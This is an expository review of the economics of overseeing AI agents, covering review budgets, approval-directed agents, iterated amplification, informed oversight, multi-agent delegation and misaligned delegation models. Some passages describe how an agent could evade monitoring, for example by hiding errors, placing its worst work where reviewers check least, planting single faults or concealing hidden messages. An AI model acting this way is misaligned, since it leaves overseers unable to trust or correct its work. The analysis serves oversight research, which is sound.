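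The decision whether to delegate at all can change abruptly. The success probability and the cost are both linear in $d$, so if delegating one task is better for the worker than doing it, delegating all of them is better still. She therefore delegates either everything or nothing, and when the two options are almost equally good for her, a tiny change in skill can switch her from one to the other.

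Suppose doing the task lowers her utility by only 1. Her utility is then 3.5 if she does it herself and 3.1 if she delegates without checking. With a checking skill of 0.35, she does everything herself. With a skill of 0.36, she delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.76. The switch raises her utility by less than 0.02 but lowers the institution's from 7.2 to about 7.05. The institution is worse off with the slightly better checker because she is skilled enough to prefer delegating, but not skilled enough for the institution to benefit from it.

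The jump is larger for poor checkers. A worker with a skill of 0.1 never finds checking worthwhile at these costs, so she chooses between doing the task and delegating it unchecked. The AI's lower accuracy reduces her expected payoff by 1.4, since its chance of success is 10 points lower and 14 is at stake. She therefore does the task herself if her cost of doing it is below 1.4. Once that cost rises above 1.4, she delegates, and the institution's utility drops from about 7.1 to 4.9.

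A better AI can have the same effect. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker whose own cost is 1 stops doing the task and delegates it unchecked, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar pressure on the whole economy. AI makes work cheaper to automate, but checking it becomes more expensive because feedback is slow and few experts can judge the work. Firms then tend to use unchecked work and let hidden risks build up.

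Huang and colleagues test whether their results hold under different assumptions. If delegation gets progressively more awkward as the delegated share grows, some workers delegate only part of the task and the jump becomes a gradual change, but the institution can still lose. Workers who overestimate the AI are more likely to delegate too much. A time limit can also push a worker towards delegating without checking, because it rules out both doing the task by hand and checking it carefully.

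In every version of the model, the checker never mistakes good work for bad. In practice she sometimes would, and would then spend time redoing tasks that were already right. The model also treats the AI's errors as accidental. An agent that hid its errors would lower the detection function, so skill measured on accidental errors would overstate the protection a checker gives.

There is little data to test the model. Huang and colleagues show how one could fit it to a study in which clinicians diagnosed patients with and without AI, using one clinician as an example. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert diagnosis in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI alone matched it in 14. With AI, the clinician matched it in 15 and took about a third less time than when working alone. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but the estimate would have been zero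 if the clinician had matched one fewer case with AI. They present this as an illustration of the method, not a test of the model.

### Spreading a limited review budget

An institution that cannot check everything has to decide what to check. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, studies an agent that gets a share $\sigma$ of its outputs right. Reviewers look at a share $r$ of the outputs, and they find and fix a share $c$ of the errors in what they see. The quality of the delivered work is then

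$$q = \sigma + (1-\sigma)\,c\,r$$

To reach a target quality $q_{\min}$, the reviewers have to look at a share of at least

$$r \ge \frac{q_{\min} - \sigma}{(1-\sigma)\,c}$$

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, the reviewers must check at least 85% of the outputs to reach 80% accuracy. They cannot reach 85% accuracy, because checking every output gives only 84%. More careful scheduling cannot solve this, so the principal needs a better agent, better reviewers or an easier task. If the agent were right 70% of the time, the reviewers would need to check only 51% of the outputs to reach 80%.

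The formula also shows how to divide reviews between tasks, since one review adds $c(1-\sigma)$ correct outputs on average. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of each of three kinds and is right 95%, 75% and 40% of the time, and the overseer has time for 100 reviews. Spreading them evenly would correct 19.5 outputs on average, while using them all on the weakest kind would correct 39. But if an error in the most reliable kind does 20 times as much damage as an error in the others, a review there prevents more damage than a review of either other kind. If all reviews take the same time, the overseer should review the tasks with the largest product of the chance of an error, the chance of catching it and the damage it would do.

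Azevedo's own allocation rule concerns something slightly different, namely how much of each kind of work to give to the agent under review. He minimises a cost of oversight that rises with the square of the amount delegated, while requiring a minimum amount of correct work overall. He also weights the cost by a statistical measure, Fisher information, which is high when the agent is almost always right or almost always wrong. Up to a ceiling for each kind of work, the amount to delegate is proportional to

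$$\sigma\sqrt{\sigma(1-\sigma)}$$

This is largest when the agent is right 75% of the time. It falls to 77% of its maximum when the agent is right 50% of the time, and to 30% when the agent is right 99% of the time. Azevedo attributes this to very weak work needing too much redoing and to reviewers rarely finding errors in very strong work. Rarely finding errors is a good reason to review strong work less, but hardly a reason to delegate less of it, since a principal who wants her time back would delegate that work first.

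He also proposes ordering reviews by $1/(\sigma(1-\sigma))$, which he says concentrates them on the most uncertain outcomes. The formula does the opposite, because it is smallest at 50%, where the outcome is most uncertain.

Azevedo's more useful warning is that review can hide how often an agent is wrong, which he calls masking. Suppose an agent is right two-thirds of the time, and reviewers check all its work and correct 70% of its errors. The delivered work is then 90% correct. A principal who mistakes this for the agent's own accuracy may stop reviewing its work, and quality will fall back to 67%. Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction. In his simulations, a policy that relied on the corrected figure gave the agent 36% too much authority.

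For these results, Azevedo assumes that every output is either right or wrong and that reviewers catch the same share of errors however much they have to read. He tested the results mainly in simulations built on the same assumptions and did not compare them against strong existing methods of allocating reviews. He also assumes that the agent does not adapt to its reviewers, but an agent that did could put its worst work where they check least.

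Choosing some outputs for review at random makes it harder for an agent to hide faults, but it protects much better against repeated faults than against a single one. Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of outputs and catch 65% of the faults in them. They have an 81% chance of catching at least one fault if the agent plants 50, but only a 3% chance of catching the fault if it plants one.

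## A capable overseer with a cheaper agent

Random checks offer little protection against a single planted fault, but an agent can also learn from them. Once Hugh has rated a few hundred of Arthur's actions, Arthur may be able to predict how he would rate the rest. Christiano's approval-directed agent relies on such predictions to choose each action $a^*$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{Hugh's rating of } a \text{ after long thought}\,]$$

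Christiano's essay for Arbital describes several ways to make these predictions. A system that understands ordinary language could answer a question about how Hugh would rate the action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Otherwise, Arthur can learn from examples. Hugh rates any past action whenever he likes, and Arthur predicts his rating of the next one.

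Hugh has to choose ratings that reflect how bad each outcome would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh could instead give a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99, below the detour's 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour.

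### Why Hugh would not do it himself

Christiano gives five reasons for Hugh to use Arthur. Only one still applies if Hugh is already good enough at the task, namely that he rarely has to rate an action. Suppose he needs five minutes to choose or rate an action. In an eight-hour day, he could take 96 actions himself. If he rates one action in a thousand, he can oversee agents that take 96,000 actions in total.

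How much time this saves depends on how well Arthur predicts. One open problem Christiano lists is whether examples alone can teach an agent what approval means, or whether it needs to share a vocabulary with its programmers. He also wants Arthur to consult the real Hugh sometimes when the stakes are high, even when Arthur believes it knows the answer, because that belief may be wrong. Hugh therefore has to answer some questions, but he can still spend most of his time on the beach where Christiano imagines him.

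The remaining reasons are about quality, specifically how the Hugh whom Arthur imagines can judge better than the real Hugh could if he had to act.

One is time, since the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that has to be made in a minute. This raises the limit set by Hugh's ability but not the limit set by Arthur's, because Arthur still has to predict what Hugh would conclude. If Arthur can't follow the reasoning, it can only guess. Very long reflection might also change what Hugh cares about. Christiano worries less about this if the imagined Hugh thinks for only a few hours under normal conditions.

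Hugh can also judge much smaller steps. A chess program could predict which lines of play he would want it to explore, instead of which move he would make. Billions of sensible small choices might together produce far better chess than his own. However, this works only if Hugh's judgements are consistent with each other. Someone who approves each of fifty small loans may be horrified by the total debt. The steps also can't get arbitrarily small, because predicting Hugh's approval itself takes computing steps, and Arthur can't seek approval for all of those.

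The imagined Hugh can use powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. But if Arthur learns from real ratings, someone has to pay for the computers and assistants each time Hugh rates an action. Hindsight also takes time, so if no one can tell for ten years whether a transit system works well, Arthur can't learn from the result this year.

Finally, Arthur can help Hugh become a better overseer, and Hugh can use that help to train a better Arthur. Christiano later developed this idea into a training method that lets a capable overseer improve its agent without doing all of the work. But a flaw in the first Arthur's advice could affect how Hugh judges the second.

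### Paying for a small share of ratings

Suppose it costs the overseer 10 to choose an action and also 10 to rate one, while the agent can act for 1. If the overseer rates a share $e$ of the actions, the running cost per action is

$$1 + 10e$$

At $e = 0.01$ the cost is 1.1, compared with 10 if the overseer does everything. Rating every action would cost 11, so delegation saves money only if the overseer rates fewer than 90% of them. Rare ratings can also be much more thorough. If the overseer spends 1,000 on each rating but rates only one action in a thousand, the cost is 2.

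With so few ratings, the agent needs something else to learn from in between. Often there is a cheap automatic reward $R$, such as the money the agent earns, that roughly tracks what the overseer wants. The agent can receive $R$ for every action. For a randomly chosen share $e$ of actions, the overseer also supplies its own rating $A$, and the agent receives a correction of $(A-R)/e$. Its expected reward is then

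$$R + e \cdot \frac{A-R}{e} = A$$

The estimate is unbiased: on average, the agent gets the reward the overseer would have given. For example, suppose a pushy sales message gets a proxy reward of 0.9, but the overseer would rate it 0.7. With $e = 0.01$, the agent receives 0.9 in 99 cases out of 100 and −19.1 in the other, for an average of 0.7. This works only if the agent can't tell in advance which actions the overseer will rate.

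The drawback is noise. For a given action, the variance of the reward is

$$(A-R)^2\,\frac{1-e}{e}$$

which grows roughly in proportion to $1/e$. In the sales example, the standard deviation is about 2, ten times the difference that the agent is supposed to learn. Averaged over 10,000 similar messages, it falls to about 0.02, but by then the overseer has rated about 100 of them. A smaller $e$ therefore makes each action cheaper without much reducing the number of ratings the agent needs. It helps most when the agent acts very often.

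Making the everyday reward $R$ more accurate also reduces the noise. If $R$ were off by 0.02 instead of 0.2, the standard deviation would be a tenth as large. The overseer can train a model to predict the overseer's ratings, then use and correct those predictions in place of $R$. This is a form of distillation, in which a model that needs less compute learns to reproduce the judgements of one that needs more.

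Like other random checks, however, sampled ratings give little protection against very rare disasters.

### From a slow overseer to a fast agent

Ratings can teach an agent only what the overseer is able to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a way to improve the overseer along with the agent, which they call iterated amplification. In the version they tested, the agent learns to answer questions:

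1. A person receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current agent answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The agent trains on the result until it can answer such questions directly.
5. The improved agent answers the easier questions in the next round.

Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification, because the person and the copies together can do more than one copy alone. Step 4 is the distillation. At first the agent answers at random, so the person does all the useful work, but later the person mostly coordinates.

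The person and the copies could keep answering questions themselves, but that would be slow. If every question splits into ten, and this happens at three levels, a single answer takes 1,111 steps, counting the original question. The trained agent answers in one step. So even an overseer that can do the task itself has a reason to train an agent, provided there are enough questions for the agent to save more work than its training takes.

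The teamwork can be inefficient. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the agent can still learn from them. They point out that human organisations often do much better than individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests. They expect neither problem among copies trained only to solve the task in front of them.

They tried the method on five kinds of puzzle. In one puzzle, the agent gets a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and must say where an item ends up after many moves. To find its position after 32 moves, one can ask where it is after 16 and then where another 16 would take it. The agent learned the puzzles almost as fast as an agent trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question.

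Iterated amplification saved expert effort because a second model learned to imitate how the expert split questions and combined answers, and then did most of that work itself. The method needed only 6,000 to 24,000 requests to the expert for each kind of puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

However, the "expert" was a short program, not a person, and the puzzles split neatly into parts. The experiments therefore show that the training can work, but not that people can split up real problems this way. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the method assumes that people can do very small pieces of a task and break larger pieces into clear parts. In its example, someone defends a computer network by considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The last part is probably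 the hardest, because two weaknesses that look harmless separately may be dangerous together.

Errors can also build up. In the puzzle with 64 items, each answer depends on two easier ones. If the easiest answers are right 99% of the time and errors are independent, answers one level up are right 98% of the time and answers six levels up are right only 53% of the time. The expert can prevent some of these errors by noticing when the answers don't fit together. In the experiments, the program returned a question mark in such cases instead of passing on a bad answer.

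### What the agent knows about its own work

Even an overseer that is a better judge than the agent may judge the agent's work badly, because it doesn't know how the agent produced it. Christiano's example is an agent that has to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needs to have seen only that one picture, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure that it is original.

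Researchers call this the problem of informed oversight. The wiki page *Informed oversight* describes it with a strong overseer $B$ and a weaker agent $A$. The agent produces an output $y$ whose true value to the overseer is $U(y)$, and receives a reward $B(y)$. If the reward reflects everything the agent knows about the true value, the agent does best by producing what the overseer wants. But the agent may have had thoughts while producing $y$ that the overseer never had. In that case the reward doesn't reflect everything the agent knows, however clever the overseer is.

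This problem comes from delegation. A principal who draws the picture herself knows whether she copied it. The problem can arise even if the agent isn't trying to deceive her, because training reinforces whatever earned high ratings. If copied pictures earned them, the agent will produce more copies.

Rejecting anything she doesn't fully understand would bring back Christiano's ceiling, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover.

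Another option is to let the overseer see how the agent reached its decision. If a program looks up a painting while it draws, a log of what it looked at would expose the copying. But if it memorised the painting during training, the log won't show it, and the overseer would have to find the painting in the numbers that make up the model, which requires a good understanding of how the agent works inside.

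The agent could also explain its actions. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares this to a tax auditor questioning a company. The overseer picks some actions at random, closely examines the agent's justifications for them, and punishes it severely if any seem subversive. This works well when a short explanation can settle the matter. *Informed oversight* gives the example of an agent filling in part of a sudoku. The overseer may not be able to tell whether the partial solution can be completed, but the agent can prove that it can by showing the rest.

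For other tasks, no such proof exists. An agent can show that a picture contains a hidden message by revealing it, but has no short way to show that a picture contains none. An agent that has hidden a message also has a reason not to reveal it. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses a proposal to reward the agent with the overseer's rating plus a bonus for an informative explanation, and points out that the two can conflict. Suppose a copied picture is rated 0.9 if the overseer believes it is original and 0.2 if not, and an honest explanation earns a bonus of 0.3. The agent gets 0.5 for admitting the copy, but 0.9 for saying nothing if the overseer believes the picture is original.

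*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* suggests making up for a small chance of detection with a large penalty. If the overseer compares each of the agent's pictures with a random thousandth of all existing pictures, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 times what the agent gains by copying. But an agent that learns only from experience would be rewarded for about 1,000 copies before it was first penalized. The deterrent would also disappear if the overseer mistook one original in a thousand for a copy, because honest work would then carry the same expected penalty as copying.

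The amplified overseer is another partial remedy. It can investigate much more of what the agent might have known, because it has several copies of the agent to help it and can spend hours on a decision that took a minute. This much effort is practical because such ratings are rare. The overseer still can't check every existing picture, and the copies helping it may share the agent's blind spots.

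### Strong models that direct cheaper ones

Developers now often have one language model split up a task and hand the pieces to others, called subagents. Unlike Hugh, the model in charge reads what the subagents return. The subagents usually don't learn from that model, so these systems test the division of labour but not the training methods above.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research tool in which a lead agent sends several subagents to search at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 directing copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

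The team wasn't cheap, however. Anthropic measures the work in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that customers pay for. Its single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On a public test of web search, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from doing more work rather than from having a strong model in charge.

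The lead agent's instructions also mattered. When it gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit at the time because they had fewer parts that agents could work on independently.

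Newer results show more clearly when directing a cheaper agent saves money. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) have OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol lead coding tasks and delegate routine work, such as searching files and running tests, to a much smaller model on a local computer. *AOrchestra* (2026) compares single models with teams in which a main agent creates subagents as needed.

| Study | Director | Subagents | Success | Average cost |
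|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Lin | GPT-6.1-Sol | GPT-6.1-Sol | 29 of 50 | $2.11 |
| Gu and Lin | GPT-6.1-Sol | Qwen3.8-27B | 29 of 50 | $0.70 |
| Gu and Lin | GPT-6.1-Sol | MiniCPM5-2B | 30 of 50 | $0.71 |
| *AOrchestra* | none | Gemini 3 Flash, working alone | 49% | $0.07 |
| *AOrchestra* | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | $0.79 |
| *AOrchestra* | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | $0.36 |

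In Gu and Lin's experiment, the cost fell by two-thirds with no drop in the number of tasks solved. Their figures leave out the cost of running the small models. Renting the larger of the two would have brought the total to $0.81. The small models did poorly on their own, with Qwen solving 5 of 30 tasks and MiniCPM none. They did well as subagents because the strong model gave them narrow jobs and wrote nearly all of the final code itself.

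A short instruction made a large difference. It told the strong model what to delegate and to take few steps itself. Without it, the team with MiniCPM solved only 22 tasks. With it, GPT-6.1-Sol could direct copies of itself for 60% of the original cost. Much of the saving therefore came from better delegation rather than cheaper agents. That team solved 34 tasks, more than either team with a small model. With only 50 tasks, this difference could be chance, and so could the apparent lack of any loss from using the small models.

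Delegation saved the largest share of the cost on long tasks. Where the strong model alone would have needed more than 200 calls, delegation cut the cost to about a quarter. Where it would have needed fewer than 25, the cost fell only to about 60%, and on 11% of these tasks delegation cost more than it saved. Delegating to Qwen also lengthened a typical task from 25 minutes to 38.

In *AOrchestra*, a team with Gemini 3 Flash as both director and subagents got better results than a single Gemini 3 Flash, but cost 11 times as much. A team of the cheap model DeepSeek V3.2, however, solved 68% of the tasks at $0.14, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone solved 54% at $0.19. A capable director also seems worth paying for. Replacing Gemini as director with the much weaker Qwen3-8B, while keeping the same subagents, cut the success rate from 80% to 57%. Further training Qwen3-8B on how to delegate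 raised it to 68%.

These savings are smaller than those in Christiano's proposal because the director takes part in every task. Gu and Lin's strong model read every report it received and still made 47 calls per coding task, down from 176. Even if the subagents had been free, the strong model's own calls would have cost a third of the original total.

Reading every report doesn't solve the problem of informed oversight either. Gu and Lin also tested their system on 694 search questions. It answered 663 correctly both with and without the small model, but using the small model reduced the cost to 41% of what it was without it. Subagents had to support their answers with quotations, and the software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited document. This catches invented quotations at almost no cost. But if a subagent overlooks a document that contradicts its answer, its quotations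 will still be accurate, and the director would have to repeat the search to discover the omission.

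## Agents that know more or can do more

A subagent that has read a hundred documents has information that the model directing it lacks. This makes its work hard to check, but it can also be a good reason to delegate. A manager may have better judgement than anyone on her staff and still make worse decisions than an employee who has visited the site or talked to the customers. In the condition for delegating, the agent's knowledge raises $V_a$. If the agent's goals also differ from the principal's, $L$ rises too, and the principal has to decide how much misalignment to accept for the extra knowledge.

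### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

Suppose a publisher has to decide how many copies of a book to print. As far as she knows, the right number could be anything from 0 to 10,000. Her sales manager knows it exactly, but he hates running out of stock and always wants to print 1,000 copies too many. She can decide alone, ask him and then decide, or let him decide.

She can't get his knowledge without his bias just by asking him. If she printed the number he gave her, he would give one that was 1,000 too high, and if she subtracted 1,000 from it, he would add 2,000. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such situations the better-informed person reveals only the range that the truth lies in.

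Here, he can credibly tell her only whether the right number is below or above 3,000. She then prints 1,500 or 6,500 copies, the middle of the range he reports. If the right number is exactly 3,000, he would like to print 4,000, which is halfway between those two, so he doesn't mind which she chooses. He prefers the smaller run if the right number is below 3,000 and the larger run if it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

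Economists call messages that cost nothing to send cheap talk. In the standard example, the right decision $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent wants $\theta + b$, and the principal's cost is the squared distance between the decision and $\theta$. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives where the ranges begin and end. If the agent's advice distinguishes $N$ ranges, the average costs are

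$$\text{decide alone: } \frac{1}{12} \qquad \text{ask first: } \frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3} \qquad \text{delegate: } b^2$$

With two or more ranges, the second part of the loss from asking is at least $b^2$. Delegating is therefore better whenever the principal would learn anything from the advice. The table lists the losses for several biases, and its last column adds a cap on what the agent may choose.

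| Bias $b$ | Decide alone | Ask first | Delegate | Delegate with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

The publisher is in the first row. Advice becomes useless once the bias reaches 0.25, because the agent would then always claim the number is high. Delegating without a cap is still better than deciding alone until the bias passes about 0.29.

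Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds more generally that a principal prefers delegating to asking the agent for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. A principal who already knows a lot can therefore accept much less bias in an agent. Suppose the publisher knows that the right number is between 4,000 and 6,000. If she prints 5,000, she is off by at most 1,000 copies, while her sales manager is always off by 1,000. She should now decide alone, although he still knows more than she does.

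The publisher can also limit the sales manager's choices. Xu, whose work on algorithms comes up below, traces this idea to the economist Bengt Holmström, who studied principals that specify a set of permitted actions and let the agent choose among them. For the publisher, the best upper limit is 9,000 copies. This limit only matters when the right number is above 8,000, since the sales manager would otherwise print more than 9,000. In those cases he prints 9,000, which is the average of the right numbers. With the best limit, delegating is better for the publisher than deciding alone for any bias below 0.5.

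A veto works differently, because the principal decides whether to use it after seeing what the agent proposes. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless their conflict of interest is extreme. A plausible reason is that an agent who fears a veto will propose whatever the principal is likely to accept, so the agent's proposal no longer reflects what he knows.

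A third person can sometimes help. Dessein identifies cases in which the principal does best by giving control to an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who keeps the decision but hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the reports, which can make it easier for the junior official to be honest. For some degrees of misalignment, the minister does better this way than by delegating.

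### Yes-or-no decisions

The sales manager's bias shifts every decision by the same small amount. When the only choices are yes and no, a biased agent makes either the decision the principal would want or the opposite one. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies this case, using the example of the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. A social worker may have information about a family that the algorithm lacks, but may also investigate too rarely because investigations take effort.

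Suppose the service wants an investigation whenever the probability of maltreatment is above 30%, but the social worker investigates only above 60%. The algorithm puts a case at 45%. If the worker's own information would move the estimate to 20% or 70%, he and the service would agree either way, and the service gains by letting him decide. If it would move the estimate only to 35% or 55%, he would never investigate, although the service would always want him to. Xu proves that delegating is strictly better only when, as in the first example, the principal (the service) would make the same decisions as the agent (the worker) if she knew what he knows.

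A better-informed agent can leave the principal worse off. Suppose the algorithm puts the probability of maltreatment in another case at 65%. A worker who knows nothing more will investigate. A worker with better information will put the probability at 55% half the time and 75% the other half, and will drop the case when it is 55%. If the service gains 7 from investigating when there is maltreatment and loses 3 when there is none, its average gain is 3.5 with the uninformed worker but only 2.25 with the informed one. Xu concludes that requiring a human to make the final decision can make some decisions worse than the algorithm would make alone.

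### When the principal doesn't know the bias

In all of these models, the principal knows what the agent wants. Xu notes that this assumption is common in theoretical work on delegation, but it is often false. If the publisher is unsure of her sales manager's bias, her expected loss from delegating is the average of $b^2$, which can be much larger than the square of the average bias.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent wants 1,000 copies too many and a 10% chance that he wants 9,000 too many, perhaps because the printer is paying him. His average bias is 1,800 copies. If the principal knew that his bias was exactly 1,800, her loss from delegating would be 0.032. Because she doesn't know his bias, her loss is 0.090, which is more than if she decided alone. Limiting him to 9,000 copies would reduce the loss to about 0.032. Such a limit is especially useful when the bias is unknown,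 because the principal doesn't need to find out which kind of agent she has.

Watching the agent may not settle the matter, since misalignment and incompetence can lead to the same bad decisions. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, therefore measure alignment and capability separately:

- Alignment is the similarity between the agent's preferences and the principal's after both are on a common scale. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
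- Capability is how much of what the agent could achieve by its own standards it actually achieves, from 0 for the worst available choice to 1 for the best.

A principal should want an aligned agent to be as capable as possible, but is better off if an agent with opposite preferences is incompetent.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model a principal who may be uncertain about how accurate an agent's beliefs are, what it values, and what it can do (its reach). They first ask when she should be willing to let an agent make every decision for her if it shares her values and differs from her only in its beliefs.

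Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that she should be willing exactly when she *totally trusts* the agent. If $X$ is any uncertain quantity, $\mathbb{E}(X)$ is the agent's estimate of it and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the principal's, total trust requires

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\,] \ge t$$

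for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$. In words, if she learned only that the agent's estimate was at least $t$, hers would be at least $t$ too.

Suppose an overseer doesn't trust an agent about the value of a painting. She expects paintings that he values at €1,000 or more to be worth only €800 on average. If he chooses for her between the painting and just under €1,000 in cash, he will take the painting whenever he values it at €1,000 or more. She loses nearly €200 on average each time he does this, so she would be better off taking the cash without asking him.

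Total trust does not require her to adopt the agent's opinions. Suppose she thinks two possibilities, A and B, are equally likely. If A is true, the agent will be 90% confident of A, and if B is true, he will be 80% confident of B. If she learned that he was 90% confident of A, she would become certain of A, because he is never that confident of A when B is true. She thinks he is underconfident but would still rather let him place her bets, because he always bets on the true possibility.

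However, trusting an agent on every yes-or-no question is not enough to justify letting him make every decision. Dorst had conjectured that it was enough if the trust extended to conditional questions, such as how likely rain is if the wind turns. He and his colleagues then found a counterexample. It has three possible states, which the principal gives probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. She trusts the agent in the required way on every question about which state is true. But a gamble that pays 29, −3 and −13 in the three states has a positive expected value for the agent whatever his opinions turn out to be, so he would always accept it. The principal expects to lose 0.26 on the gamble and would rather he declined.

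### Why different values rule out delegating everything

Herrmann and colleagues then consider an agent whose values differ from the principal's. They prove that the principal should let such an agent make every decision only if it prefers an act $a$ to an act $b$ whenever she would do so after learning its beliefs and values.

The proof needs only one disagreement. Suppose that if she learned the agent was of a certain kind, she would prefer $a$ and the agent would prefer $b$. One can then construct a decision whose two options have the consequences of $a$ and $b$ if the agent is of that kind, and are identical otherwise. Delegating this decision leaves her worse off if the agent is of that kind and makes no difference otherwise, so she loses on average. She still has to delegate it, because she agreed to delegate every decision.

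The result is therefore strict partly because "every decision" includes some that nobody will ever face. It also doesn't measure how much the principal loses. An agent who would spend one cent of her money to gain €1 for himself fails the test, just as one who would spend €100 does. A principal who delegates only some decisions needs to consider only the disagreements that could arise in those decisions, and how much she could lose from them.

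Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. She will be able to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price $x$ she doesn't yet know. The agent will think rain is either 60% or 40% likely. She believes he is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if he says 60% and certainly stay dry if he says 40%.

She should let him decide, whatever the price. If the ticket costs less than 0.4, he buys it whether or not it is going to rain, as she would. If it costs more than 0.6, he never buys it, and neither would she. Between those prices, he buys it only when it is going to rain. At a price of 0.5, this earns her 0.25 on average, while deciding alone would earn her nothing. They still disagree about some purchases. For example, if he thinks rain is 60% likely and the ticket costs 0.9, he refuses to buy it, but she would want to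 if she knew his opinion.

In this example, the two disagree only about probabilities, and both want her to make money. The same point can hold when their values differ too. Suppose he also receives a private commission, worth 0.1 to him, whenever he buys a ticket. He then buys at prices up to 0.7 when it is going to rain and up to 0.5 when it isn't. By the same arithmetic, she never does worse than she would alone. With a commission of 0.2, however, he buys at a price of 0.55 whether or not it is going to rain, and she loses 0.05 on average. How much misalignment she can accept depends on which decisions she delegates and how much better his information is.

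### Weighing accuracy against misalignment

If the principal doesn't know which decisions will come up, she can compare how well she and the agent would do on average. Herrmann and colleagues do this by scoring decisions to accept or reject a gamble. The score is the losses from wrong decisions minus the gains from right ones, each measured by the size of the payoff, so lower is better.

In their first example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she decides for herself, she always opens it, since it is worth 2 on average. If Bob decides for her, he first learns one value that is not in the box. But he values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which.

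Herrmann and colleagues give Alice a score of −2.0 and Bob a score of −0.92, and conclude that she should not delegate. But the gains in their state-by-state table add up to 43/12, not the 32/12 in their calculation. With that correction, Bob's score is −1.83, so Alice should still decide for herself, but only by a narrow margin.

Alice's expected payoff per box is 2.00 if she works alone and 1.92 if she delegates to Bob. If Bob shared her values, delegating would give her 2.33, because he would leave the box closed after learning that it doesn't contain 8. His information is therefore worth 0.33 to her, and his misalignment reduces her payoff by 0.42.

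In the second example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225. Alice never opens it, because she would lose 12.5 on average. Bob again learns one value that isn't in the box, and Alice pays him $50. He values each amount by its square root, so a loss of 400 counts as −20 and a gain of 225 as 15. Herrmann and colleagues calculate scores of −58.3 for Bob and −12.5 for Alice, and recommend delegating.

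Alice would lose money by following this advice. In the published table, she pays Bob's fee only when he opens the box, which he does half the time. Her average payoff is about −2.1, compared with 0 if she never opens it. If she pays him every time, as the text suggests, her average payoff is −27.1. Without a fee, he would earn her an average of 22.9.

The score is misleading here because it compares different sets of problems. In these two examples, it equals the average value of the boxes minus twice what the decision-maker earns from them. If Alice and Bob face the same boxes, whoever has the better score also earns more. But Bob's fee makes every box worth $50 less when he decides, so his score improves when he avoids losses that exist only because of the fee. Because he opens exactly half the boxes, this improvement cancels out the effect of the fee on the boxes he does open, and his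 score would still be −58.3 if he charged $5,000.

Herrmann and colleagues also say that Bob's aversion to risk protects Alice from the box with −400 in it, but the protection comes from his information. Taking square roots shrinks the largest amount most, and here that is the loss, so Bob opens the box if he learns that 25 is not in it, even though the remaining values average −25. An agent with Alice's values would open it only after learning that −400 was elsewhere, and would earn her 29.2 on average before any fee. Bob's different attitude to risk reduces that by about 6.

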